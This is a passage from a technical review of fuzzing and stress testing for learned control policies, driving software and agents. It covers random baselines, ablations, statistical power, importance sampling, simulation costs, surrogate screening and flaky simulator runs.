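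The replication counted failures without sorting them into kinds, which may undervalue coverage. The researchers also plotted the failures on two-dimensional maps. On CARLA and the landmark game, the failures found by random sampling were spread widely, while those found by the fuzzers were concentrated in a few clusters. The CARLA map reduces 406 dimensions to two, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that a tester who wants variety might sometimes prefer random sampling.

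### The spacecraft that nobody could break faster

The three methods tied on the spacecraft task, Lunar Lander, which should have suited a guided search. A test sets only two numbers, the horizontal and vertical components of the initial push on the craft. The policy failed in about 0.5% of cases, so failures were rare enough for guidance to matter. Mazouni and Gotlieb ran the policy from four million evenly spaced starting points and found that the failures formed dense regions, including one in a corner of the input space. This contradicted their suspicion that the methods had tied because the failures were evenly scattered.

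So clustering alone isn't enough for guided search to find more failures. Perhaps the mutations were too small. The push ranges from −1,000 to 1,000 in each direction, and a small change to a seed in the middle of a large safe region produces another safe landing. Or the reward may not fall until the craft is almost certain to crash, in which case it couldn't guide the search before then. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and Mazouni and Gotlieb left the question for later work.

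The fuzzer could also have a modest advantage despite the tie. At a failure rate of 0.5%, random sampling finds about 25 failures in 5,000 tests, and chance typically moves that number by five in either direction. A fuzzer that was 20% better would find about 30, and with only five repeats that difference is hard to distinguish from chance.

### Faults in the original code

Pang and colleagues, who created MDPFuzz, had reported that coverage clearly increased the number of crashes. Before rewriting the fuzzer, Mazouni and Gotlieb ran the original code and found several faults:

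- In the landmark game, the fuzzer stored the final state of a run where it should have stored the starting state. Mutated runs therefore began at or near their end and were very short.
- In the same game, the code shifted each starting state to measure the change in reward but then ran the unshifted one.
- In the walking task, about 20% of mutations changed nothing.
- The coverage-free version was missing from three of the four tasks. In the fourth, it still computed the coverage that it didn't use, which slowed it down.

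The researchers repaired these faults and compared the two fuzzers over equal time. The coverage-free version now found more failures on three of the four tasks. In most cases, it needed less than six hours to run as many tests as the full version ran in twelve. When they left the faults in place for the landmark game, they reproduced the original conclusion, so the faults were probably present in the original experiment. They also suspect that the original baseline wasted time on coverage calculations, which would have made coverage guidance look better than it was.

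CARLA, the most realistic of the seven tasks, was the exception. Coverage guidance found more crashes with the original code, but in the rewritten code the version without it found 33% more than the guided version. Several differences between the implementations could explain this. The original code caps each factor in the density at 1 and updates its statistical models with only a fraction of the states in each run. The replication also fixed random settings that the original had left free. Three repeats on each side are too few to tell which difference mattered, so the evidence from CARLA remains contradictory.

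The original study had no random baseline, but its data allow a rough comparison. Before fuzzing the CARLA driver trained by reinforcement learning, Pang and colleagues sampled starting states at random for two hours and saw one crash. Twelve hours of fuzzing then produced an average of 162 crashes, about 27 times as many per hour, although a rate based on one crash is very uncertain. Together with the replication's six wins out of seven, this suggests that some kind of guidance helps, even if this form of coverage doesn't.

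Mazouni and Gotlieb recommend against MDPFuzz's coverage model but say more research is needed before extending that conclusion to coverage guidance in general. Their caution seems right, because MDPFuzz's density over whole state sequences is only one way to define new behaviour. It has little in common with BehAVExplor's groups of similar motion or U-Fuzz's ranked lists of memory records.

### Later comparisons with random baselines

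Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared five fuzzers with random testing on three tasks: MountainCar, a toy problem in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley; BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot; and driving in CARLA. Each method ran five times, for 12 hours each time. A crash counted only if a second, more reliable policy completed the task from the same start, which excluded impossible scenarios.

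The table shows the average number of crashes, and the number of groups into which a clustering algorithm sorted the CARLA crashes by the car's motion:

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA | Groups in CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 10.4 |
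| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 8.4 |

QDFuzz looks for failures that differ in behaviour. G-Model trains a generative model to produce unusual scenarios. CureFuzz rewards scenarios that a small network predicts badly, and SeqDivFuzz stops a run early if it resembles previous ones.

On the two simpler tasks, random testing beat four of the five fuzzers, in large part because it was faster. In the walking task, it completed about 445,000 tests, while G-Model completed about 101,000 and SeqDivFuzz about 7,400. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz also discarded so many seeds that they ran out before the time was up.

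A simulated drive takes much longer, so all six methods completed between 1,900 and 2,400 tests on CARLA. The overhead no longer determined the ranking, and three of the five fuzzers found more crashes than random testing. MDPFuzz found 85% more, but the standard deviation of its results was about 160 crashes, which is larger than its lead over random testing.

MDPFuzz's success here is consistent with the replication, which had shown that simpler heuristics often beat the coverage mechanism. Kang and colleagues therefore used an updated version of MDPFuzz. They call this version lightweight, which suggests that it left out the density model. Its crashes on CARLA were also the least varied, falling into two groups, compared with 6.2 for random testing.

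*SafePlanner* (2026) found a clearer benefit from guided search in a seven-hour test of a driving system's planning component. Guided search found ten bugs, while random inputs found four and no new ones after the third hour. Random sampling finds common faults early and then mostly repeats them, so a short experiment can make it look better than a long one would.

Reinforcement learning has a more mixed record as a way to guide the search. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022) introduced MORLOT, which learns how to change a driving scenario to violate many safety requirements at once, and reported that it detected significantly more violations than random search. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) repeated the work and couldn't confirm the advantage. When the researchers gave the learner a single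 objective instead, it significantly outperformed random testing. Pursuing many objectives at once may have made the reward signal too hard to learn from.

A greedy search, which always moves to the best neighbouring option, can do little better than random sampling. *TESTNAV* (2026) looks for combinations of disturbances that hurt a system's performance while changing its input as little as possible. In one comparison of how quickly each method found the best trade-offs between these two aims, TESTNAV scored 0.704, greedy search 0.557 and random search 0.510. TESTNAV keeps a varied set of candidates and treats the two aims separately, which probably prevents it from getting stuck.

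*No Attack Required* (2026) tested software agents' skills, which are packaged instructions that extend what an agent can do. Its fuzzer found violations of the skills' specifications in 120 of the 402 skills. In a separate trial on 50 skills, the fuzzer still reached 82% of its usual coverage with feedback switched off. A language model wrote the mutations, so many inputs were probably well chosen even without feedback.

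### Equal time or equal tests

Comparing two methods over the same number of tests can give the opposite result from comparing them over the same number of hours. In the walking task of Kang and colleagues, 5.56% of QDFuzz's tests ended in a crash, compared with 1.81% of random tests. But random testing ran more than three times as many tests in the same 12 hours and found 9% more crashes.

Running guided search and random sampling for the same number of tests shows whether the coverage signal helps find failures. A fair report also compares them over the same amount of time, because computing the signal leaves less time for running tests. That second comparison depends on the simulator's speed. When each test is slow, computing the signal takes up a smaller share of the total time, so a fuzzer that loses to random sampling on a fast toy problem may win on a slow, realistic one with the same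 signal.

Which fuzzer is better also depends on how much time is available for testing. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021), a framework for comparing fuzzers, distinguishes between the number of bugs found within a period and the time taken to find each one. A project that runs its fuzzer for months will care mostly about the total, while a team with one night of testing before a release needs the fuzzer that finds bugs early.

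### Distinct failures or repeats

Counting failures can favor a fuzzer that triggers one weakness 100 times over one that finds ten weaknesses once each. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) ran DriveFuzz 1,000 times and recorded 169 failing runs. Of these, 150 involved running a red light, 23 a collision and ten a stuck car (some runs had several labels). A hypothetical fuzzer with 60 failures, 40 of them collisions, would have a lower total but would probably be more useful. The labels also need checking, because a manual audit found 13 runs whose labels differed from DriveFuzz's records and another 19 that the auditors weren't sure about.

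The term "unique crash" can mislead. Kang and colleagues treat two crashes as different if either the starting state or the path that follows differs, so a car that hits the same wall from two starting points a centimetre apart produces two unique crashes. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) criticised papers on ordinary fuzzers for counting unique crashes with crude rules instead of counting distinct bugs. Distinct bugs are harder to count in a learned policy because there is no faulty line of code to identify each one. The BehAVExplor team sorted the violations by hand to address this.

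### Testing each signal separately

If a fuzzer beats random sampling, the credit may belong to the starting seeds, the mutations, the graded measure or the coverage. An ablation removes one component and keeps the rest. For a fuzzer with two signals, five versions would separate most of the effects:

| Version | Mutates seeds | Keeps dangerous runs | Keeps new runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | no | no | no |
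| Unguided mutation | yes | no | no |
| Danger only | yes | yes | no |
| Novelty only | yes | no | yes |
| Both signals | yes | yes | yes |

The replication of MDPFuzz tested three of these versions. It shows that mutation and reward together usually beat random sampling, but not how much each contributed. An ablated version also should not spend computing time on the component it is meant to lack, as it did in the original MDPFuzz code.

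Many experiments don't allow enough for chance. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* recommends repeated trials, statistical tests and at least 24 hours per run. In *SoK*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 papers on fuzzing, mostly of ordinary software. They report that researchers have since interpreted "repeated" as anything from three to 20 times and often skip the statistical tests. They also tried to reproduce eight of the papers but could not fully support the claims.

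Three runs of each fuzzer are too few for the usual test, the Mann-Whitney U-test, to find a difference at the customary 5% threshold. The test ranks all the results together and calculates how often chance would separate the two methods at least as well. Six ranks can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. Even if every run of one fuzzer beats every run of the other, chance would produce an equally extreme division, in either direction, in two of those 20 cases, or 10%. With five runs of each, the figure drops to two in 252, or 0.8%.

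### Failures found and failures expected

A guided search can double the share of failing tests, as FATE-VLA did with the robot policies it tested, without changing how often the system fails in use. Comparing two versions of a policy by the number of failures a fuzzer finds is also risky. Kang and colleagues retrained the walking policy on crashes that QDFuzz had found. QDFuzz then found 41.5% fewer crashes in the retrained policy, but MDPFuzz found 30.7% more than before. On a fixed set of 1,000 random tests, the failure rate rose from 1.6% to 1.9%. Those three additional failures could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the robot had become more reliable.

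Teams that use fuzzing to find faults need a separate random test set to measure progress. The set has to stay out of the training data, and each kind of scenario should appear in it as often as it does in real use.

### Importance sampling

Random tests give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate but spend most of their time on easy scenarios. Importance sampling deliberately tests dangerous scenarios more often and then corrects for having done so. Each test gets a weight, which is the scenario's probability in ordinary use, p(x), divided by its probability in the tests, q(x):

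estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ fᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of tests, and fᵢ is 1 if test i failed and 0 if it passed.

In this invented example, a pedestrian steps out late in 1% of ordinary drives, but the tester makes it happen in half of the tests:

| Scenario | Share of ordinary drives | Share of tests | Weight | Tests | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
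| Pedestrian steps out late | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 1,000 | 200 | 4.00 |
| Any other drive | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 1,000 | 1 | 1.98 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 2,000 | 201 | 5.98 |

The car failed in about 10% of the tests, but its estimated failure rate is 5.98/2,000, or 0.3%. Reporting 10% as the failure rate would overstate the risk by a factor of more than 30.

The benefit is a more precise estimate for the dangerous scenario. With random sampling, 2,000 tests would include about 20 late pedestrians and four collisions with them, and chance would typically shift the collision count by two. Chance typically shifts the weighted figure of 4.00 by only about 0.25.

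The other row shows the method's weakness, because a single failure supplies a third of the estimate. If that run had passed, the estimated rate would be 0.2%, and with two such failures it would be 0.4%. When the tester misjudges which scenarios are dangerous, a few unexpected failures with large weights can dominate the result. If the tests leave out a scenario entirely, the estimate omits its failures.

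A fuzzer's ordinary output doesn't fit this formula because testers usually can't calculate q(x). The chance that the fuzzer generates a particular scenario depends on which seeds it kept, and so on the results of all the earlier tests. But a tester can use fuzzing to learn which scenarios are dangerous, write down a fixed distribution that favours them, and draw a fresh set of tests from it. The weights are then easy to compute if the tester also knows how common each scenario is in ordinary use.

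### Searching for the likeliest failure

Fuzzers that reward danger alone may return failures that almost never happen outside the simulator. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treats this search as a reinforcement learning problem in which the learner controls the environment and the system under test is a black box.

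At each time step, the learner chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a turn by another aircraft. Each disturbance has a known probability. If the disturbances are independent, the probability of the whole sequence is the product of these values, so the learner can add up their logarithms as it goes:

score = Σ log₁₀ p(disturbance at step t), with a large penalty if the run ends without a failure

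Suppose a collision can happen in two ways. One needs three disturbances that each have a probability of 0.1, which gives a score of −3. The other needs a single disturbance with a probability of 0.0001, which gives a score of −4. The learner should settle on the three disturbances, which together are ten times as likely as the single one. A fuzzer that minimises distance would rate the two collisions equally, because the distance is zero in both.

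Lee applied adaptive stress testing to a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system to find the most likely routes to a near mid-air collision. A variant finds failures that occur in one system but not another, which helps a team check that a new version hasn't introduced a weakness. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), Moss, Lee and colleagues tested software that predicts an aircraft's path, and the method found more failures, and more probable ones, than the baseline methods did. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a deep reinforcement learner found failures that were more likely than those found by a tree search, and it found them more efficiently.

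The ranking is only as accurate as the probabilities it is based on. Engineers may know how often a sensor misreads a distance, but they have much less data on how often a pedestrian turns back halfway across a road.

The most likely failure may also account for only a small part of the total risk. Suppose one route to a collision has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and 1,000 other routes each have a probability of 1 in 100,000. The search would correctly report the first route, but the others together are 100 times as likely. Fixing only the reported failure would lower the accident rate by about 1%.

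## The cost of simulation

A fuzzer for ordinary programs can be useful even when nearly all of its tests find nothing, because it runs them so quickly. *FuzzPilot* (2026) reports that AFL++ ran roughly 13,000 inputs a second per worker on a small parser. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) describes one source of this speed. AFL starts the program once and then clones the waiting process for every test, so it doesn't repeat the start-up work.

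For each test, DriveFuzz loads a map, sets the weather, places the other vehicles and pedestrians, starts the driving software, waits until it is ready, and then simulates the drive frame by frame. Kim and colleagues measured an average of 150 seconds per test, long enough for AFL++ to run the parser on almost two million inputs.

Simulation took 94% of that time. DriveFuzz's own modules, which mutate the scenario, check for violations, score the driving and write the log, took the other 6%, or about 9 seconds. Those 9 seconds include an average of 300 retries to find a physically possible scenario.

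If these modules took no time, DriveFuzz would complete only 6% more tests. Speed matters much more for an ordinary fuzzer such as AFL++. Asking a language model for every mutation, at 100 milliseconds a call, would slow AFL++ from 13,000 inputs a second to about ten, so the model's inputs would have to be 1,300 times as productive to compensate. The same call would lengthen a DriveFuzz test by less than 0.1%. A fuzzer that must simulate every test therefore gains far more from choosing better tests than from choosing them faster.

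### What one run costs

Simulators differ widely in speed. In *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), each test took about 30 seconds in CARLA and 320 seconds in BeamNG.tech, another detailed driving simulator.

Robots controlled by frontier models are slower still. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) allowed such models three hours per attempt. On two tasks with a gift box, Claude Opus 5.5 took about 29 minutes per task, while a version of π0.5 trained on those tasks took about two. The simulation pauses while the model decides on its next command, so slow decisions don't make the robot clumsier, but they do make the test longer. A faster physics engine would probably save little time, because the smaller π0.5 finishes the same tasks in about two minutes.

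For software agents, the main cost is often the bill for the model. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of tasks on websites, recorded costs of $386 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $166 with GPT-6.1 Sol for 300 tasks, or about $1.29 and $0.55 per task. The longer tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which agents do in a command-line terminal, averaged $48.40 and 94 minutes across models. Inexpensive runs can also be slow. Language-model agents in *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark in simulated physical environments, cost at most about 26 cents per run but took around 16 minutes per task.

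At a failure rate of 0.5%, the 598 random runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure would cost, one after another:

| System under test | One run | 598 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software in DriveFuzz | 150 seconds | 25 hours |
| Robot arms controlled by π0.5 | 2 minutes | 20 hours |
| Robot arms controlled by Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 minutes | 12 days |
| Web agent using Claude Opus 5.5 | $1.29 | $770 |
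| Agent on long terminal tasks | $48.40 and 94 minutes | $29,000 and 39 days |

Judging the runs adds little. In *WebArena-Pro*, a smaller language model judged all 300 web tasks for less than $4.

Failed runs can cost much more than successful ones. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $664 per unsolved task and $101 per solved task, though part of the difference may be because the unsolved tasks were presumably harder. If a guided search doubled the share of such failures from 20% to 40%, the average cost of a run would rise from $214 to $326, so the search would find only 31% more failures per dollar. In driving, failed runs tend to be short because DriveFuzz stops the simulation at the first violation.

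### Stopping runs early

Most runs of a good system pass, so a tester could save more by stopping those runs early. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this for software agents, and also stops runs that are bound to fail. It uses two classifiers trained on the logs of earlier agents, one to predict success and one to predict failure. The classifiers use signs such as repeated actions, error messages and the time since the agent last edited a file. As soon as either classifier is confident enough, EarlyEval ends the run and records the predicted result.

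In one example from the EarlyEval paper, an agent had to fix a faulty file path. It made its only source code change at step 23 of 45 and spent the rest of the run testing. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, EarlyEval ended about 35% of runs early, with 95% accuracy, and saved 26% of the steps. If cost is proportional to steps, the same budget would pay for about 35% more runs.

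A fuzzer would probably gain less from stopping runs early. EarlyEval learns from other agents' attempts at the same tasks, whereas a fuzzer keeps generating new ones. Its accuracy is also less informative when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.5%, a classifier that always predicts a pass is 99.5% accurate but finds no failures. The harm may also come late in the run. An agent that fixed the bug at step 23 could still delete the user's files while cleaning up at step 40. It seems safer to stop a run only when the danger has clearly passed, for example once every other vehicle has left the car's path.

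### Running simulations in parallel

DriveFuzz ran four simulations at once on a server with eight graphics cards, one for each simulator and one for each copy of the driving software. It found 34 bugs in a week, completing about 16,000 tests if all four simulations ran the whole time. Kim and colleagues suggest using more or faster graphics cards but didn't measure how much they would help. Running tests in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't change the total computing time or, if a frontier model controls the robot, the cost of using the model.

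Aggarwal and Welleck say that robot simulators can run thousands of episodes in parallel, but they don't report a speed. For the gift-box tasks, they had a frontier model write a control program, then ran the program from 2,048 starting states without calling the model again. This saves compute, but it tests the program rather than the model.

Random sampling benefits fully from parallel simulation because no test depends on another. A guided search loses some of its advantage when tests run in parallel, because it uses earlier results to choose later tests. FATE-VLA, for example, retrains its surrogate model after each of its 200 tests. If it ran 100 tests at a time, it would have to choose the first 100 without any results and the second 100 after only one round of training.

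### Filtering scenes with a surrogate

A surrogate model can reject scenes before anyone simulates them. Suppose a fuzzer generates 1,000 scenes, of which 5% would fail. The surrogate catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the safe scenes, and the fuzzer simulates only what it flags:

| | Simulated | Skipped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would fail | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Would pass | 95 | 855 | 950 |
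| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 simulated scenes, 40 fail, which is about 30% instead of 5%. At 150 seconds each, the simulations take 5.6 hours instead of 42. In general, if p is the share of scenes that fail, r the share of failures caught and f the share of safe scenes wrongly flagged, the filter multiplies the failures per simulation by

gain = r / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

The gain here is 5.9, and it approaches r/f, which is 8, as failures become rarer. But at a failure rate of 0.5%, the filter would raise the share of failing simulations to only about 4%. If the tester cares only about the number of failures found, then for rare failures, halving the false alarms helps more than catching the last fifth of the failures.

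The surrogate flags scenes that resemble earlier failures, and the fuzzer simulates only those scenes. The failures it skips may be the ones the tester most needs to see. Suppose 40 of 50 failures happen because objects stand too close together, and the other ten because the target is transparent. A surrogate trained on crowded scenes could catch all 40 and miss all ten. It would still catch 80% of failures, but the tester would never learn that the robot can't handle transparent objects. More testing wouldn't correct this, because the surrogate gets new training data only from scenes it has flagged.

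Sorokin and colleagues found a similar pattern. One method they tested used a surrogate to predict how dangerous a driving scenario would be, and simulated the scenario only when the prediction was too uncertain to separate a pass from a failure. They grouped the failures from all methods by features such as the car's speed, braking and distance from others. In an emergency-braking scenario, the surrogate method found more than twice as many failures as simulating everything, but its failures fell into only 11% of the groups, compared with 60% for simulating everything. The surrogate's predictions also steered the search, so the method may have missed groups by staying in one region as well as by skipping individual scenes.

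A partial remedy is to simulate a random sample of the skipped scenes. In the example with 1,000 scenes, simulating 100 of the 865 skipped scenes gives a 71% chance of finding at least one of the ten missed failures. But the share of simulations that fail drops from 30% to about 18%.

### Screening with a cheap simulator

A simpler simulator can do the screening instead of a surrogate. It still runs the real driving software, but it replaces the simulated sensors with the true positions of everything nearby and uses simpler physics. SimFusion combines a cheap simulator with an expensive one as follows:

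1. It runs a sample of scenarios in both simulators and records whether they agree on pass or fail.
2. It trains a classifier to predict agreement from the scenario's parameters, such as the speeds of the car and a pedestrian.
3. During the search, it uses the cheap simulator if the classifier is more than 80% confident that the two would agree. Otherwise it uses the expensive one.
4. It mutates and recombines the most dangerous scenarios, using scores from whichever simulator ran them.

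The researchers also checked failures from the faster simulator in the slower one before counting them. They argue that it is easier to predict whether the two simulators will agree than to predict the outcome of a drive, because the classifier doesn't have to model the whole driving system.

They tested Autoware Mini, a small version of Autoware, and FrenetiX, a motion planner. Each method ran six times per scenario, for between 2.5 and 6 hours. The table shows the average number of confirmed failures per run, with the share of failure groups covered in brackets:

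| Method | Emergency braking | Cut-in | Highway lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap simulator only | 17 (23%) | 0 (0%) | 6 (22%) |
| Expensive simulator only | 76 (60%) | 129 (83%) | 16 (77%) |
| Surrogate | 164 (11%) | 88 (17%) | 37 (55%) |
| SimFusion | 247 (94%) | 177 (100%) | 44 (88%) |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as testing with the expensive simulator alone and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate method. It used 31% fewer expensive simulations than testing with that simulator alone.

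SimFusion's advantage came from a higher share of failing tests, and saved time explains little of it. The faster simulators were only about two to four times as fast as the slower one, and in the cut-in scenario SimFusion completed slightly fewer tests than the slower simulator alone (305 compared with 320). Sorokin and colleagues suggest that each simulator ranks scenarios differently and that the search benefits from both rankings.

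The SimFusion paper also credits the learned classifier, because SimFusion found 17% more failures on Autoware Mini and 22% more on FrenetiX than a version that chose the simulator at random. But if those percentages apply to the averages in the table, the random version also clearly beat the expensive simulator alone, and about 70% of SimFusion's gain over that simulator came from mixing simulators rather than from the classifier.

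Collecting the classifier's training data for Autoware Mini also took 7.4 hours. Running SimFusion once on each of the two Autoware scenarios takes another 5.5 hours and finds about 424 failures. At its average rate, the slower simulator would find about 480 in the same 12.9 hours. The classifier saves time only when a team reuses it, as the researchers did over six runs.

Like a surrogate, SimFusion misses failures in the scenarios it screens out. When the researchers reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator, 20% failed in the slow one for emergency braking and 16% for the lane change. The braking figure is about the same as the failure rate of the search that used only the slow simulator, so passing in the fast simulator was weak evidence of safety. The missed failures are also unlikely to be random, because a simulator that gives the car the pedestrian's exact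 position can't reveal that the car's sensors would have failed to detect the pedestrian.

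## Test runs that do not repeat

If a car comes within half a second of a collision, a guided fuzzer keeps the scenario as a seed. This assumes that another run would be about as dangerous, which is wrong in many simulators. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) describes a CARLA scenario in which the car under test meets a red car at a four-way stop. Over ten runs with nothing changed, the car sometimes got through safely, sometimes became deadlocked with the red car, and sometimes collided with it. The car also sometimes forced its way out of the deadlock and hit both the red car and a motorcyclist.

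A test is flaky if it passes on some runs and fails on others even though nobody has changed anything. A fuzzer has problems even when the pass/fail result stays the same, if the graded measure or the coverage changes from run to run.

### Where the variation comes from

Some of the variation is deliberate. Simulated drivers may choose manoeuvres at random because real drivers are unpredictable, and a simulated laser scanner may drop a few measurements. The system under test can be random too. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) studies a program by the lift manufacturer Orona that uses a randomised search to decide which lift answers each call. Language models usually pick each word at random from a set of likely ones.

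A computer's random numbers all follow from a starting number called the random seed, which is unrelated to the seeds in a fuzzer's queue. Fixing the random seed repeats the whole sequence of numbers, and therefore these deliberate choices.

Other variation is accidental, and a random seed doesn't control it. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) explains how it arises in simulators built on game engines, such as CARLA. The engine splits its work into threads, which the operating system can run in a different order each time. The order can change the result because computers round after each calculation. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Osikowicz and colleagues list rounding as a separate cause, but Chance and colleagues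 argue that it gives the same wrong answer every time unless the order changes. That seems correct, so the tester should look for the cause in the scheduling.

Rendering can also affect the physics. Some engines set the length of each physics step to the time it took to draw the previous picture. A busy computer draws more slowly, so the car moves in larger steps and follows a slightly different path. Timing also affects the rover in the experiments by Valle and colleagues. A neural network steers it from camera images, but processing times and message delays vary, so the rover acts on different images from run to run.

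| Source of variation | Does a fixed random seed control it? |
|---|---|
| Random manoeuvres by other road users | yes |
| Simulated sensor noise | yes |
| Random choices inside the policy | yes, if the tester can set its random seed |
| Word choice in a language model | usually, if the tester runs the model; less reliably through an online service |
| Order in which threads run | no |
| Drawing times and message delays | no |

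Accidental variation can also interfere with variation that a test introduces on purpose. If two simulated drivers take numbers from the same random sequence, a change in thread order can give each driver the number meant for the other, and the closed loop then enlarges any resulting difference.

### How often results change

Chance and colleagues repeated scenarios with pedestrians and vehicles in the CARLA simulator, keeping everyone's actions fixed. Across repeats, the standard deviation of a road user's position at a given moment reached 59 centimetres. They consider 1 centimetre acceptable for tests in a town, and CARLA stayed within that only when the computer ran at 75% of its capacity or less and the simulation stopped at the first collision. A team that fills its server with parallel simulations to save time may therefore make its tests less repeatable.

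A difference in position doesn't always change the verdict. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, separate the two effects. If f₁ to fₙ are the values of a graded measure over n runs of one test, then

soft flakiness = max(f₁, …, fₙ) − min(f₁, …, fₙ)

A test is hard flaky if its value is above the pass mark in some runs but not in others. Across five combinations of a simulator and a driving system, 4% to 68% of the tests showed notable soft flakiness, and 1% to 74% were hard flaky. The lowest rates came from the combination that tested only whether the car stayed in its lane. In the other four, more than 6% of the tests were hard flaky on at least one graded measure.

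Osikowicz and colleagues call a scenario potentially flaky if the number of violations of any kind differs between runs. They ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each with TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving system, and 40 of them (31.3%) were potentially flaky. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, the same team ran 220 shorter scenarios in a newer version of CARLA, and 43.6% were potentially flaky. Because both the scenarios and the software changed, the increase doesn't show that CARLA has become less repeatable.

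These percentages probably overstate how often the verdict changes. A scenario with one collision in some runs and two in others counts as flaky, although the car fails every time. In the most variable scenario of the first study, a bug let the car drive straight through a street barrier in every run, and CARLA reported anything from zero to five collisions. But ten runs can also miss rarer changes. If a scenario turns out differently in 5% of runs, ten runs have a 60% chance of all showing the usual result.

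The later study also compares everything the driving system saw and did in two runs of the same scenario. Similarity in CARLA fell below 10% after 12 seconds, but small differences can produce a score this low because it is the product of the similarities of all observations and actions so far. Twelve seconds contain 480 observations and actions, so an average match of 99.5% would give a score of about 9%.

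In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, the two runs had already diverged by the third observation, so Osikowicz and colleagues think that fixing how CARLA sets up a scenario would make it much more repeatable. High repeatability is possible in MetaDrive, a lighter simulator. None of its 200 scenarios was flaky in the first study and only three of 1,000 were in the second, though it ran a simpler driving system in simpler traffic. Even in MetaDrive, the team had to reset the environment explicitly before each scenario to get identical runs.

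### Failures that don't come back

Suppose a scenario makes the car crash in 30% of runs. A tester who reruns each failure once to confirm it will see a pass 70% of the time and may throw the scenario away. The chance of at least one more crash in n repeats is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which is 94.2% for eight repeats and 96.0% for nine, so the tester needs nine repeats for at least a 95% chance of seeing the crash again. For a scenario that fails in 10% of runs, the tester needs 29 repeats.

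A scenario that fails in 30% of runs will usually pass the first time, so it never gets a confirmation run. Of 100 such scenarios, about 30 will fail on the first run, and about nine of those will fail again on a single confirmation run.

Amini and colleagues compared random testing that ran each scenario once with random testing that ran it several times and kept the worst result. Repeating the runs revealed between 12 and 888 more failures, depending on the set-up. It also used more simulations per scenario, so the comparison doesn't show that repeating runs is the better use of a fixed budget. But if rerunning scenarios can change the failure count by hundreds, one fuzzer's modest lead over another may be weak evidence that it is better. Amini and colleagues warn that the usual ways of comparing test methods may be unreliable for this reason, and many of the driving comparisons described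 earlier used the same simulators.

### The lowest reading is mostly luck

A search for the lowest time-to-collision (TTC) has a different problem. Imagine 100 scenes that are all equally dangerous. In each one, the minimum TTC averages 2.0 seconds over many runs, but single runs vary around that average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds. The fuzzer runs every scene once. The lowest of 100 such readings lies about 2.5 standard deviations below the average:

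2.0 − 2.5 × 0.3 = 1.25 seconds

The fuzzer will rank the scene with that reading as the most promising seed, although it is no more dangerous than the other 99. If the tester runs it again, the expected reading is 2.0 seconds. With 1,000 scenes, the lowest reading would be near 1.03 seconds, so a longer search increases the error.

A lucky reading also makes the fuzzer discard real improvements. Suppose the fuzzer mutates this seed and produces a scene whose average is 1.7 seconds, a clear improvement on 2.0. If the fuzzer keeps only mutations that score below their parent, the new scene has to score below 1.25 on its single run. That is 1.5 standard deviations below its average, so the fuzzer will discard the better scene about 93% of the time.

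### Noise that looks like new behaviour

Accidental variation can also take a run into a new coverage cell, even if the mutation has no effect. Hu and colleagues, for example, use one-metre squares for trajectory coverage. If a car's path runs parallel to the grid, a sideways shift of 59 centimetres moves it into the next column 59% of the time, while a shift of 1 centimetre does so only 1% of the time.

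If noise alone causes 5% of runs to reach a new cell, 1,000 runs will add about 50 seeds to the queue even if none of the mutations has any effect. Software agents have the same problem. When a language model happens to search four times instead of three, the sequence of tool calls is new even though the user's request is the same.

A tester can measure this by rerunning a few unmutated seeds and finding the share of repeats that count as new coverage. If that share is close to the share for mutated inputs, the coverage signal is mostly noise. Coarser cells would reduce this noise but also merge behaviours that differ.

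New behavior that appears by chance can still be useful. The collision with the motorcyclist came from an unchanged scenario, but it showed that the car could crash this way. It would be a mistake to credit the last mutation with the collision and expect similar mutations to produce more.

### Repeating runs and estimating probabilities

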